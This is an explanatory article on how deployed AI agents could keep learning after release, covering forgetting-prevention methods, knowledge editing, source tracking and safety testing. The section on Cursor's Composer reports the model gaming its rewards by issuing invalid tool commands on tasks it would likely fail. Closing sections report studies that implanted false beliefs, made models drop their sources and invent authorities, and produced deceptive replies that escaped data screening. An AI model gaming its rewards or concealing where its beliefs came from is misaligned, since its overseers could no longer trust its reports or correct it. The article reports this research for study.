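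$$\tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 - 1)^2$$

The new example pulls w₁ towards 0 and the spring pulls it towards 1, so it stops at 0.5. Nothing pulls on w₂, so it stays at 1. The model now gives 1.5 for the old input instead of 2, and 0.5 for the new input instead of 0, so both answers are off by 0.5. In general w₁ stops at λ/(1 + λ), so changing λ reduces one error and increases the other by the same amount, and the two always add up to 1.

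This penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for a rise in w₂ making up for a fall in w₁. The full importance matrix does, because it has an entry for every pair of weights as well as for each single weight. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes from the old values, the full penalty is ½(Δ₁ + Δ₂)². Lowering w₁ by 1 and raising w₂ by 1 keeps this penalty at zero, so training reaches (0, 2) and both answers are right.

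The full matrix is too big to store for a large network. With a billion weights, it would have a billion times a billion entries. The matrix is symmetric, so only half of them need to be stored, but at two bytes each that half would still take up a million terabytes. The diagonal, with one entry per weight, takes up two gigabytes. The full matrix is exact in the two-weight model only because the error there is quadratic. In a deep network, even the full matrix describes the old error well only near the old weights.

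EWC still worked in its first tests. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then the same digits with their pixels scrambled in one fixed way, then in another, and so on. Ordinary training caused severe forgetting. An equal penalty on every weight left the network too little freedom to learn the new task, while EWC let it learn new tasks and keep the old ones. A replication with the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting, but slightly slower learning.

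The DeepMind team then trained a network on sets of ten Atari games. The network learned to play several games with EWC, but never more than one at a time without it. The system also had help from a short-term replay store for each game, a method for identifying which game it was playing, and a few weights reserved for each game. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, cites experiments on simulated manipulation tasks in which EWC retained earlier skills less well than ordinary fine-tuning and was also worse at learning new ones.

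*In-Cell Learning* (2026) takes a stricter approach, confining each weight to a small interval fixed before training rather than just pulling it back toward its old value. At a high learning rate, an unrestricted version lost all its earlier ability, while the restricted version stayed close to the original model and still learned new facts. Each setting had only one run, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the intervals do prevent the weights from drifting without limit.

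### Separate and sparse weights

Another way to protect old weights is to freeze them and train new ones. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two small trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable weights, compared with nearly 17 million weights in the original.

If each task has its own adapter, the old tasks aren't forgotten, because their weights never change. But the system has to choose the right adapter for each request, and *Physical AI* lists retrieval, routing and maintenance among the drawbacks. Separate adapters also make unification harder. If the return limit is in one adapter and the inspection schedule is in another, learning a new limit won't update the schedule. A single adapter for everything avoids the routing but brings back forgetting, because while it is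 switched on it also changes the model's answers to old questions.

Lin and colleagues at Meta tried an approach in between. They took a language model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses it, and a value, which contributes to the output. For each token, the model does four lookups, each selecting the 32 slots whose keys fit best, and combines the values of the selected slots.

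Few slots take part in any one prediction, but training all of those still caused catastrophic forgetting. Some slots help with grammar or other general matters, so a change to them affects many answers. The team therefore borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document. The score of slot i is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_{j} c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{n_i + 1}$$

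where c(i) is how often the new batch uses the slot, B is a set of 1,000 batches of general text, and n_i is the number of those batches that use the slot. Take two slots that the new batch uses equally often. If 900 of the general batches use one of them and only 9 use the other, the second slot's score is about 44 times higher. Training changes only the slots with the highest scores, 500 of them in the main test.

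In that test, the models learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each from a batch of paraphrases. Their scores on a different collection of questions then fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with sparse memory, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods. Sparse memory kept its advantage when the models learned from Wikipedia passages instead.

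The method has two weaknesses. It needs a model with a memory layer, which most models lack, although *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models. It also protects only the memory slots that the general text uses. Because the usage counts stay fixed, a slot that stores something the agent learned last month can look free to overwrite. This did no obvious harm in the test on 1,000 facts, where accuracy kept rising during training, but an agent would have to update the counts to protect what it has learned.

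### Choosing the direction of each step

The full EWC matrix succeeded in the two-weight model because it protected a combination of weights. A training program can get the same result by changing the update step. The new example pushes the weights in the direction (−1, 0). Only the part of that push along the old input, (1, 1), changes the old answer. Removing that part leaves (−½, +½), so w₁ falls and w₂ rises by the same amount. Their sum stays at 2 as the weights move to (0, 2).

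In a real network someone has to decide which directions to protect. Earlier methods worked this out from old data. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, take the directions from the weights. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which detects one pattern in the input, multiplies it by a certain strength and produces one pattern in the output. The strongest parts appear to carry much of what a trained model can do. The team's method, Subspace Tuning, keeps every step out of them:

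$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = (I - P_{\text{out}})\, \Delta W\, (I - P_{\text{in}})$$

ΔW is the change that ordinary training would make to the matrix W, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. P_in and P_out pick out the portions of the change that lie along the input and output patterns of the strongest parts, and the brackets remove those portions. The team usually protected 99% of the parts. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, that leaves 41 input patterns and 41 output patterns unprotected, so training can adjust 41 × 41 = 1,681 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

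The projection has to be applied after the training algorithm has rescaled the step. Most developers train with Adam, an algorithm that rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its slope, so that weights with tiny slopes still move at a reasonable speed. This rescaling can move a projected step back into the protected directions. When Chavan and colleagues applied the projection before Adam, 69% of the total change ended up in those directions, compared with none when they applied it afterwards.

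They tested the method on Qwen3 models, which they trained on written-out reasoning in four subjects. After ordinary fine-tuning on science, models of every size scored 30 to 40 points lower on tests of older abilities. With Subspace Tuning, models with 8 billion weights or more stayed within about one point of their original scores and learned science at least as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. This is among the strongest results so far, but the real difference between the methods may be somewhat smaller. The team didn't fully tune the learning rate for each method, and Joshi and colleagues had already shown that a lower rate can prevent much of the forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning. The team also hasn't tried models with hundreds of billions of weights yet.

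Han and colleagues found that Adam also causes forgetting in another way. A language model has a row of output weights for each token in its vocabulary. When the model trains on text that never uses a certain token, every step pushes that token's row slightly in the direction that makes the token less likely. The slope g may be minute, but because it always has the same sign, Adam's step is roughly

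$$\eta\, \frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon}$$

The constant ε is normally 10⁻⁸, so a weight with a slope of 10⁻⁷ moves by 0.91η, nearly a full step. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ shrinks that step to about 0.001η, while a weight with a slope of 10⁻³ still moves by 0.91η. In tests with models of up to 12 billion weights learning Korean, raising ε for the output weights alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings. Training was unstable in the eighth.

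The benefit depends on the new text. When the models trained on English instructions, whose words they already used constantly, the change removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. So the change would help an agent that moves to a new language more than one that learns a new return limit from an English e-mail. Still, Adam's rescaling does seem to cause some of the forgetting, since Lin and colleagues also saw less forgetting with sparse memory when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent.

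### Training on the model's own answers

The methods so far restrict how training can change the weights. Another approach is to change what the model trains on. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate text that someone else wrote, while in on-policy training it learns from answers it writes itself. Reinforcement learning usually works this way, with a reward for good answers.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry, software tool use and a simulated robot task. Both methods reached similar scores on the new task, but reinforcement learning left the models' older abilities almost unchanged, while fine-tuning caused them to lose much more.

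A small example shows why. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time. It gives a correct answer in one wording 30% of the time and in another wording 10% of the time. If training rewards every correct answer equally, the two wordings rise to 75% and 25% and keep their proportion of three to one. If a demonstration happens to use the rarer wording, imitation pushes that wording towards 100% and suppresses the other, though there was nothing wrong with it. Researchers measure the difference between two such sets of probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

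$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here p is the old distribution over answers and q is the new one. The divergence is 0.92 for the rewarded model and 2.30 for the imitator. The rewarded model's distribution is the closest to the original among all distributions that contain only correct answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that reinforcement learning converges to this distribution under certain conditions.

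They then tested whether the divergence predicts forgetting. In a small image-recognition network, the divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while an EWC-like measure of how far the important weights had moved explained only 58%. In language models, the divergence explained 71%. The strongest evidence came from a network trained by ordinary imitation on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible. It forgot even less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. So the advantage comes from staying close to the old behaviour, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that.

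Forcing a model to stay close to its original state doesn't necessarily reduce forgetting. Chavan and colleagues added a penalty on divergence to ordinary fine-tuning. A weak penalty failed to prevent forgetting, and a strong one limited new learning without preserving the old abilities. Divergence may be a good indicator of damage even if controlling it doesn't prevent the damage.

Reinforcement learning is also poorly suited to teaching new facts, because it can only reward answers the model already gives at least occasionally. If the purchasing agent's model has never connected this supplier with 14 days, it may never produce the right limit, leaving no correct answer to reward.

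Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get round this by using the context window. A model that has the e-mail in front of it can answer correctly without any training. Their method uses that version of the model as a teacher:

1. The model answers a question without help. In this role it is the student.
2. The same model gets the question again, this time with a worked example or a document in its context. As the teacher, it assigns its own probabilities to each next token in the student's answer.
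3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The student learns from its own sentences, so the training is on-policy, but the new information comes from the document. In a test with software tools, the model solved 42% of the tasks alone and all of them with a demonstration. The teacher's behaviour was also closer to the original model's, at about half the distance of a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

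To test new facts, the team used Wikipedia articles on natural disasters from 2025, which the model had not encountered. Training on the articles themselves produced 9% fully correct answers, compared with 80% for fine-tuning on questions and answers, 89% for self-distillation, and 91% for giving the model the right article. On questions that required the facts without mentioning them directly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, self-distillation scored 98% and fine-tuning 80%. This is some evidence of unification, since the model could use what it had learned in a new context.

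Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a capable model. A model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, while one with 7 billion did four points better and one with 14 billion did seven points better. The student sometimes picks up phrases such as "Based on the text..." and uses them even when it hasn't been given a text.

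Later tests of self-distillation were less favourable. Chavan and colleagues found substantial forgetting when models used it to learn from long reasoning. In one sequence, the model lost 20 points in finance while learning science, whereas a model trained with Subspace Tuning lost none. The two methods can be combined, because self-distillation determines the training signal and Subspace Tuning restricts the update step. Combining them also reduced the invented references to documents.

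### Models that prepare their own training

An agent that updates its own weights also has to decide how to train on what it has come across. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) presents SEAL, a system in which a model writes "self-edits". *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that in practice a self-edit consists of training data and settings such as the learning rate. SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model with each self-edit and tests the copy. It then trains the model to write more self-edits like those that led to correct answers.

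On visual puzzles, self-edits led to the right answer 20% of the time before this training and 72.5% of the time after it. Without any adaptation, the model solved none. The test covered only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had also chosen puzzles that a model of this size could solve with good training. Each self-edit was applied to a fresh copy of the model, so the result shows that a model can learn to produce useful self-edits, but not that it can accumulate what it learns from them.

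Test-time training updates a model's weights while it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model keeps learning to predict the next token of the text it is given, which compresses the text into its weights. Earlier training prepares it to do this well. A standard model looks back over the whole text for each new token, so each token takes longer as the text grows. The new model's time per token stays constant, and at 128,000 tokens it is 2.7 times faster than the standard model. This makes a single long document faster to process, but an agent that kept the updates through the next thousand documents would have the same interference problem as any other network.

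### Long sequences of updates

Most of these experiments involve one new task, or two or three in a row. Chavan and colleagues trained a model on finance, then pathology, then science. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model's scores fell by 28 points in pathology and 18 in science after the finance stage alone, and it later lost 9 points of its gain in finance. With Subspace Tuning, the model kept all three skills near the levels it had reached.

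Longer sequences are much harder. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) compares combinations of methods on a long series of question-answering tasks. With replay alone, the model answered everything correctly just after learning it, but its accuracy was only 12.5% by the end of the series. The best combination reached 56.4%, though results varied widely between runs. It used replay and two other methods, one of which gives each task an adapter that overlaps as little as possible with the other tasks' adapters. The methods evidently solve different parts of the problem, but an agent that forgot almost half of what it learned would still not be a cumulative learner.

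Continued training can also reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to learn new things. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) derive how training on one token changes the prediction of another, both immediately and over many updates. In their account, some updates directly conflict with old knowledge and others erode it slowly. Over longer periods, updates also alter the internal structure through which later lessons reach the weights, so those lessons have less effect. A method that prevents the direct conflicts may therefore still leave a network that learns less and less.

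### Weight updates in production

The clearest case of frequent weight updates in a commercial product is Composer, the coding model in Cursor, a tool for writing software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company behind Cursor trained the model on users' reactions. In each cycle, the company collected billions of tokens from user interactions, turned the reactions into rewards, and adjusted all the model's weights. It then tested the new version for serious declines and released it to users if it passed. Each cycle took about five hours.

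The speed helps keep the training on-policy, since the data come from the version being trained or one very close to it. In a comparison between versions, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest but come from real work at large scale. Most of the model's ability still comes from training before release. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the developers of Composer 2.5 started with the openly available weights of another model, Kimi 2.5, and trained that model further on code and in simulated tasks.

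The rewards sometimes reinforced bad behaviour. At first the company discarded examples in which the model called a tool with an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because that avoided a penalty. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed both problems and changed the rewards. So people were still supervising what the model learned, which was general behaviour more than particular facts such as a supplier's terms.

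*G-CAST* (2026) describes a shopping agent whose work is closer to the purchasing example. Customers' demands widened over four periods, and a model that wasn't updated did worse and worse. The developers retrained the model and tested each candidate on questions from all the periods so far, a set that grew from 100 to 400 questions. Such a test can stop a harmful update from reaching users even if the training method does nothing to prevent forgetting, but it only detects losses that the questions cover.

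Public tests of long deployments remain limited. *ContinualDrive* (2026) compares updated driving software with the version already in use, but it groups recorded drives by type of situation instead of putting them in chronological order. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for factory inspection, presents products in sequence but leaves out the changes in cameras and quality standards that a real factory would face over the years.

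### Protection for false knowledge

None of the protective methods distinguishes true knowledge from false. In EWC, importance measures how much the old answers depend on a weight, whether or not those answers were right. If the purchasing agent's model learned the 30-day return limit thoroughly, the penalty will resist the change to 14 days as firmly as it protects the invoice deadline. With replay, if the store still contains last year's e-mails about the 30-day limit, the model will keep relearning the old rule until somebody finds and removes them. Subspace Tuning protects the strongest patterns in the weights, which may include an outdated belief.

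Most of the methods also don't check whether new data is correct. Sparse memory fine-tuning stores a false statement as efficiently as a true one. Reinforcement learning does reject some of the model's attempts, but it relies on a reward that can distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Self-distillation trains the model as if the document in the teacher's context were correct, and an error in that document is more serious because the model also learns to use it for indirect questions. If the supplier's e-mail were forged, the model would repeat the false limit when asked about returns and might also use it to plan inspections and compare suppliers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues list learning from unreliable demonstrations and from conversations with users as future work.

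## Why a deployed network does not go on learning by itself

If a training method removed forgetting completely, the purchasing agent's model could learn the 14-day return limit and keep the invoice deadline, the prices and everything else it knew, but four problems would remain. First, the training would work just as well on a forged e-mail as on a genuine one. Second, the new limit would have no place of its own in the weights, so the agent could not look up where the limit came from. Third, something outside the network would have to choose the e-mail and start the training. Fourth, the developers' safety tests would have covered only the model as it was before the change.

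### No measure of truth in the training loss

A language model's loss on each token is the token's surprisal,

$$\ell = -\ln p$$

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the model reads that the supplier accepts returns within 14 days, and gives "14" a probability of 0.1. The loss is 2.30. After some training the probability is 0.9 and the loss is 0.11. The numbers would be the same if the e-mail were forged, because the formula contains only the text and the prediction.

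Gradient descent takes a larger step on an implausible sentence than on a plausible one, whereas a careful reader would want more evidence before accepting a surprising claim. As the model's score for the observed token rises, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The rate is 0.9 at the start of this example and 0.1 at the end.

Large collections of text contain many errors, and models trained on them still answer most common questions correctly, so training might favour truth indirectly. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with mathematical problems that each appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the correct answer's share of the probability:

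$$s = \frac{c}{c + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n}$$

Here c is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and f₁ to fₙ are the probabilities it gave to all the wrong answers that the error-generating program could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%. Earlier studies compared the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, which makes models look better than they are. If ten wrong answers share half the probability equally, each gets 5%, so the correct answer is ten times as probable as any one of them even though the model gives it no more probability than the wrong answers combined.

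When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct answers a 59% share, while smaller models showed no preference. When the errors consistently followed a single false rule, the correct answers' share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong answers being slightly shorter. Consistency doesn't explain everything, because the correct answers were still preferred over another false rule that spoiled only the first step of a calculation. The models were small and the text was of a narrow kind, but the result suggests that random typing errors in a supplier's e-mails would do less harm than an outdated web page that the supplier had copied into forty product listings.

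A network can also learn cues to reliability. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), a model was first trained on statements with two tags, one for a reliable source and one for an unreliable source. It later absorbed new statements more strongly if they had the reliable tag, although nobody had programmed it to. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows mathematically how a simplified language model can come to represent true and false statements differently, which improves its predictions.

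Larger models contain such information too. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights, on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The model then wrote similarly wrong answers to new questions, but when given answers to choose from, it still assigned higher probabilities to the correct ones.

So a network can represent the difference between true and false, but the ordinary loss does not use it directly. This is partly an engineering problem, and developers could add a check that decides which text is used for training. Another limit applies in principle to every kind of learner. If all the documents an agent reads repeat the same consistent falsehood, and nothing else it knows contradicts it, more reading will not expose the error. The agent has to get evidence from somewhere else, for instance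 by trying to return something on day 20.

### Correlation and cause

The loss also rewards a network for learning accidental patterns. MIT Technology Review's *deep learning could reveal why the world works the way it does* describes handwritten digits that researchers coloured so that colour predicted the digit better than shape did. A neural network recognised 84.3% of the digits when the colours followed this pattern and 10% when the researchers reversed them.

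Thórisson considers this a basic weakness of neural networks. Computer Weekly's *Icelandic researcher advocates for an overhaul of artificial intelligence* quotes Thórisson as saying that networks rely exclusively on statistical representations and so "cannot reliably separate spurious correlation from causally-dependent correlation", even when their training data includes causal information. As a result, Thórisson says, they cannot signal when their output is made up. The underlying reason, according to *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning* (Thórisson, 2021), is that causes have a direction, and an agent that keeps only the statistical association loses the information it most needs in order to act. *The Future of AI Research* (Thórisson and Minsky, 2022) concludes that general intelligence requires a single system that unifies causal relations, reasoning and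 cognitive development.

The purchasing agent could run into this problem with late deliveries. Suppose 40% of the orders it marks "urgent" arrive late, compared with 10% of the others. The mark may cause the delays, because urgent orders go through a congested depot, or the agent may mark orders as urgent only during shortages, which cause the delays. The agent can't tell which explanation is right from the training loss, however long the record is, because both predict the same marks and delays.

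The agent could test whether the mark or shortages cause the delays by tossing a coin to decide which orders to mark. If the mark causes the delays, the rates will stay at 40% for marked orders and 10% for unmarked ones. If shortages cause them, and there is a shortage half the time, both rates will be 25%.

Thórisson is therefore right that passive records can be insufficient to identify a cause. But a system that reasons with explicit causal statements would have the same problem with the same records. A model trained by acting, as in reinforcement learning, does receive causal evidence, because it observes the results of its own choices. A coding agent, for example, runs a small experiment when it changes one line and reruns the program.

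Even passive training can teach a model how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), agents trained only to imitate experts could later discover and use causal links absent from their training data, as long as they could intervene when tested. Language models learned similar strategies from a few worked examples with explanations. Thórisson's remark about making things up is also too strong as a general rule, since the model that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on wrong answers could still tell many of them from correct ones.

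### Beliefs without an address

Thórisson also objects to how neural networks store knowledge. A learner's first ideas are often wrong, so it will hold competing hypotheses for a while. To weigh them against the evidence and discard the worse ones, it must be able to pick out each one. Thórisson concludes that pieces of knowledge must be "individually addressable", and that the design of current neural networks prevents this.

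In a database, an agent can look up and change a single fact. The entry for the return limit can hold the figure, the e-mail it came from and a note that the sales desk confirmed it by phone. If the e-mail turns out to be forged, the agent can find and delete everything that came from it. A network has no separate entry for the return limit, because the weights that produce "14 days" also help to produce many other answers.

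According to Thórisson, though, rabbits also have to compare hypotheses in some form when they plot a path through the forest, even though they may be unable to inspect or explain the process. If a rabbit's brain can do this, a network may not need separate readable records to do it either. Thórisson also allows that future networks might learn cumulatively after significant modifications.

#### How knowledge editing works

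Knowledge editing tries to replace one fact in a network by changing a small set of weights, without retraining the whole model, even though the network was not built to store each fact in a specific place. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the dominant approach. This approach first finds the layer and the token with the most influence on the answer, where the token is often the last one in the subject's name. It then changes the weights in that layer so that the network's internal state at that token leads to the new answer.

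Let k be the state that enters the layer, and m the output that would lead to the new answer. The smallest change to the weight matrix W that turns k into m is

$$\Delta = \frac{(m - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k \cdot k}$$

For any other input k′, this edit shifts the layer's output by

$$\Delta k' = (m - Wk)\,\frac{k \cdot k'}{k \cdot k}$$

The last factor measures the overlap between the two inputs, and the same kind of overlap caused the damage in the two-weight model. An edit spreads to similar inputs whether or not their answers should change. If questions about the invoice deadline overlap strongly with the edited question about returns, the model's answer for the deadline may shift towards 14 days. If questions about the inspection schedule overlap little with the returns question, the model will still put the inspection on day 25, unless it works out the date from the return limit each time.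 Editing methods therefore add a second term that protects a sample of other knowledge. AlphaEdit, one of the best-known methods, confines the change to directions that the sample doesn't use. This reduces the side effects but doesn't update the schedule.

#### Failures to carry a change through

A good edit has to change some neighbouring facts and leave others alone. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a person who joins a new team. Facts that depend on the team should change, but the person's nationality should not. Researchers test this with the RippleEdits benchmark. *PropMEND* (2025) describes the benchmark's question types, and *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits, each made on its own. The examples in this table assume an edit that makes a Ms Berg the chief executive of a company.

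| Question after the edit | AlphaEdit | MEMIT, an earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| The same fact in other words | 100% | 13% |
| A logical consequence: which company does Ms Berg run? | 21% | 19% |
| One step further: where was the company's chief executive born? | 48% | 26% |
| Another starting point: who runs the firm that makes our chairs? | 0% | 0% |
| An unaffected fact: where is the company's head office? | 60% | 22% |

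The zeros may exaggerate the problem, because the model might not have been able to answer such indirect questions before the edit either. Even so, in the rest of the AlphaEdit column, the model can rephrase the new fact but often fails to use it.

Liu and colleagues found simpler failures when they tested edited models on negated sentences. One edit changed a model's answer for the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After that edit, "English" is the one wrong way to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On one commonly used set of facts, a Llama model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6% of the ordinary questions and to 73.1% of the negated ones. This is understandable because the model processes text from left to right, so its state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next, and the edit acts on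 that state.

All nine methods in the study had this weakness, but its severity varied. On another set of facts, the same Llama model gave the edited answer to fewer than 10% of the negated questions, so Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they say the methods "collapse entirely" on all four sets.

In a further test, edited models had to judge whether the new statement was true or false. A Qwen model edited with AlphaEdit completed the sentence with the new answer 86.0% of the time, but judged the statement true only 31.2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so in most cases the model was probably still relying on what it had learned before the edit.

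Standard tests had hidden some of these problems. *CRANE* (2026) explains that they often feed the model the words of the desired answer while measuring how well it predicts them, so the model never has to write the answer unaided. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that scores dropped sharply when models had to answer questions as they would in normal use, and that the methods failed badly after many edits in a row. In *CRANE*'s main example, an edit labelled a picture of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit passed the standard test, but when the model wrote out its reasoning, it recognised the building and rejected the edit. Although the model was right in this case, the same behaviour could make it reject a true update.

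#### Deeper changes and lost sources

Training a model on many documents teaches it a new claim better than editing its weights does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model with 70 billion weights believe false statements, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They tested whether the model used the statement when it wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, and whether it maintained the statement when questioned. The editing method AlphaEdit did poorly on all the tests. With a persuasive prompt, the model used the statement but gave it up under pressure. Training on 40,000 varied synthetic documents, mixed with as many ordinary web texts, often produced a belief that passed all the tests, although beliefs in blatant falsehoods remained fragile.

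This is good evidence that weights can hold a new belief together with its consequences. But an agent that learned 1,000 facts a month this way would need 40 million synthetic documents a month. The self-distillation method from the previous section needed far less text per fact, but researchers tested it on events not covered in the model's training data, so there was no old belief to replace.

The more deeply a model holds a belief, the harder it is to trace where the belief came from. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that when an ordinary model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They then trained the model to treat facts in the prompt as its own knowledge, using documents about thousands of other false facts. The trained model often left out the source, invented supporting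 authorities and dismissed the true fact as outdated. This counted as success because they wanted to test models under false assumptions, but it would be a serious fault in a cumulative learner, because a belief without a source is hard to withdraw.

Some of this loss is avoidable. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each training document an identifier and trained a model to cite the right identifier with its answers. This worked on synthetic data with little harm to the model's general predictions. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, describes methods that need no identifiers and instead estimate how much an answer's probability would change if part of the training data had been given more or less weight. Both approaches can identify a source document, but neither records whether anyone checked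 it.

The context window avoids this problem for as long as the text is in it. Each fact there has a position, a sender and a date, and the surrounding program can remove it. The model does learn from this text, since its behaviour changes with what it reads. In the self-distillation tests, a model with the right article in its context window answered slightly better than any retrained version. So present-day weights lack addresses for individual facts, but an agent as a whole doesn't have to. Researchers have not yet shown that weights can hold a large number of beliefs that an agent can trace and revise individually, but they have not proved it impossible either.

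### Who decides when and what to learn

Nothing in a network's weights starts a training run. Engineers collect and clean the data, choose the loss, set the learning rate and decide when to stop. Dupoux and colleagues describe this as learning "outsourced" to human experts. In their view, AI systems, unlike animals, cannot select their own training data, switch flexibly between ways of learning, or sense how well they are doing.

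Their proposal has three parts. System A learns from observation, by predicting parts of its input from other parts, as language models do in their first stage of training. It copes well with large amounts of data, but it has no means of deciding what to look at next, and it struggles to tell correlation from causation. System B learns from action. It looks for the policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest average value of

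$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on up to the last step, T. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. System B can find new solutions by trial and error, but it often needs a huge number of trials and a well-defined reward.

System A can predict the results of actions, so System B doesn't have to try them all. System B can move, look and experiment to gather better data for System A. Today's language models go through both kinds of learning, but in a fixed order chosen by engineers.

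System M, for meta-control, is the new element. It would monitor signals such as uncertainty and prediction error, and use them to decide where to send data, which system should learn and when to replay old memories. In the purchasing agent, the e-mail about returns would cause a large prediction error. System M could then store the message, have System B check the supplier's website, and pass the confirmed limit to System A for training overnight.

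Dupoux and colleagues suggest producing System M through a process modelled on evolution rather than writing it by hand. In an inner loop, an agent learns throughout a simulated life, and an outer loop adjusts the agent's starting design according to how well that life went. This would take a great deal of computing, because the outer loop would need millions of data points and each life provides only one. If one simulated life took an hour to compute, a million would take 114 years on a single machine. They call the design a blueprint and report no experiment with it.

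A much simpler program can already fill part of this role. The code around a model can save every message that contradicts a stored note, open a task to check it, and start a training run at midnight. Dupoux and colleagues' own design strengthens this point, because they want System M's basic rules to stay fixed during the agent's life, like an ordinary program's. That leaves the question of whether evolution would find better rules than engineers can write.

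Good rules for deciding what to learn are hard to write. An agent guided only by prediction error would study forged e-mails and random strings of characters, because both are very surprising. Dupoux and colleagues cite evidence that infants instead pay most attention to sequences of intermediate complexity, from which they can learn the most. They also point out that children consider how trustworthy a teacher is, whereas AI developers choose reliable sources for the model. Current systems lack an internal trigger for learning because of how they are engineered, and adding one would be easy. Choosing well what to learn is much harder, partly because it depends on knowing what is true.

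### Safety tests and later changes

Developers test a model before they release it, and the results apply to the weights they tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that safety evaluations become unreliable when a system keeps learning in use. An agent may pass every test, then learn from its work and behave differently. Either a change to its weights or a new note in its memory can cause this.

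Villegas-Suarez and colleagues give the most direct evidence that even a small update can matter. They trained a model on mathematical answers that it treated as false, then asked it unrelated questions. Some of its replies were misaligned, meaning that they conflicted with the behaviour developers want, for instance by being deceptive. The share of misaligned replies rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong answers to over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so a test of ability would have missed the problem.

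They then updated one fact at a time, using 12 recent events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome. One version of the training data came from a model told to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. The other described a coherent world in which the false outcome had happened. Models trained on the coherent version believed it more deeply and became less misaligned in 11 of the 12 cases. With the first version, misalignment was higher the more strongly the model still believed the truth. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another, with one fact a clear exception.

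Screening the training data didn't help. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, and a language model acting as a judge flagged at most 1.2%, although both caught most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice used for comparison. A method that examined the model's internal response could detect that the data was false but couldn't identify which version would do more damage.

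All the implanted facts were false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a true update would carry the same risk if it contradicted the model's existing beliefs, because the model cannot distinguish true updates from false ones. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and a true fact might be easier to implant because other new information would support it. If they are right, an agent's most valuable updates could also be the riskiest, and shallow edits that leave an old belief in place would be worse than thorough retraining.

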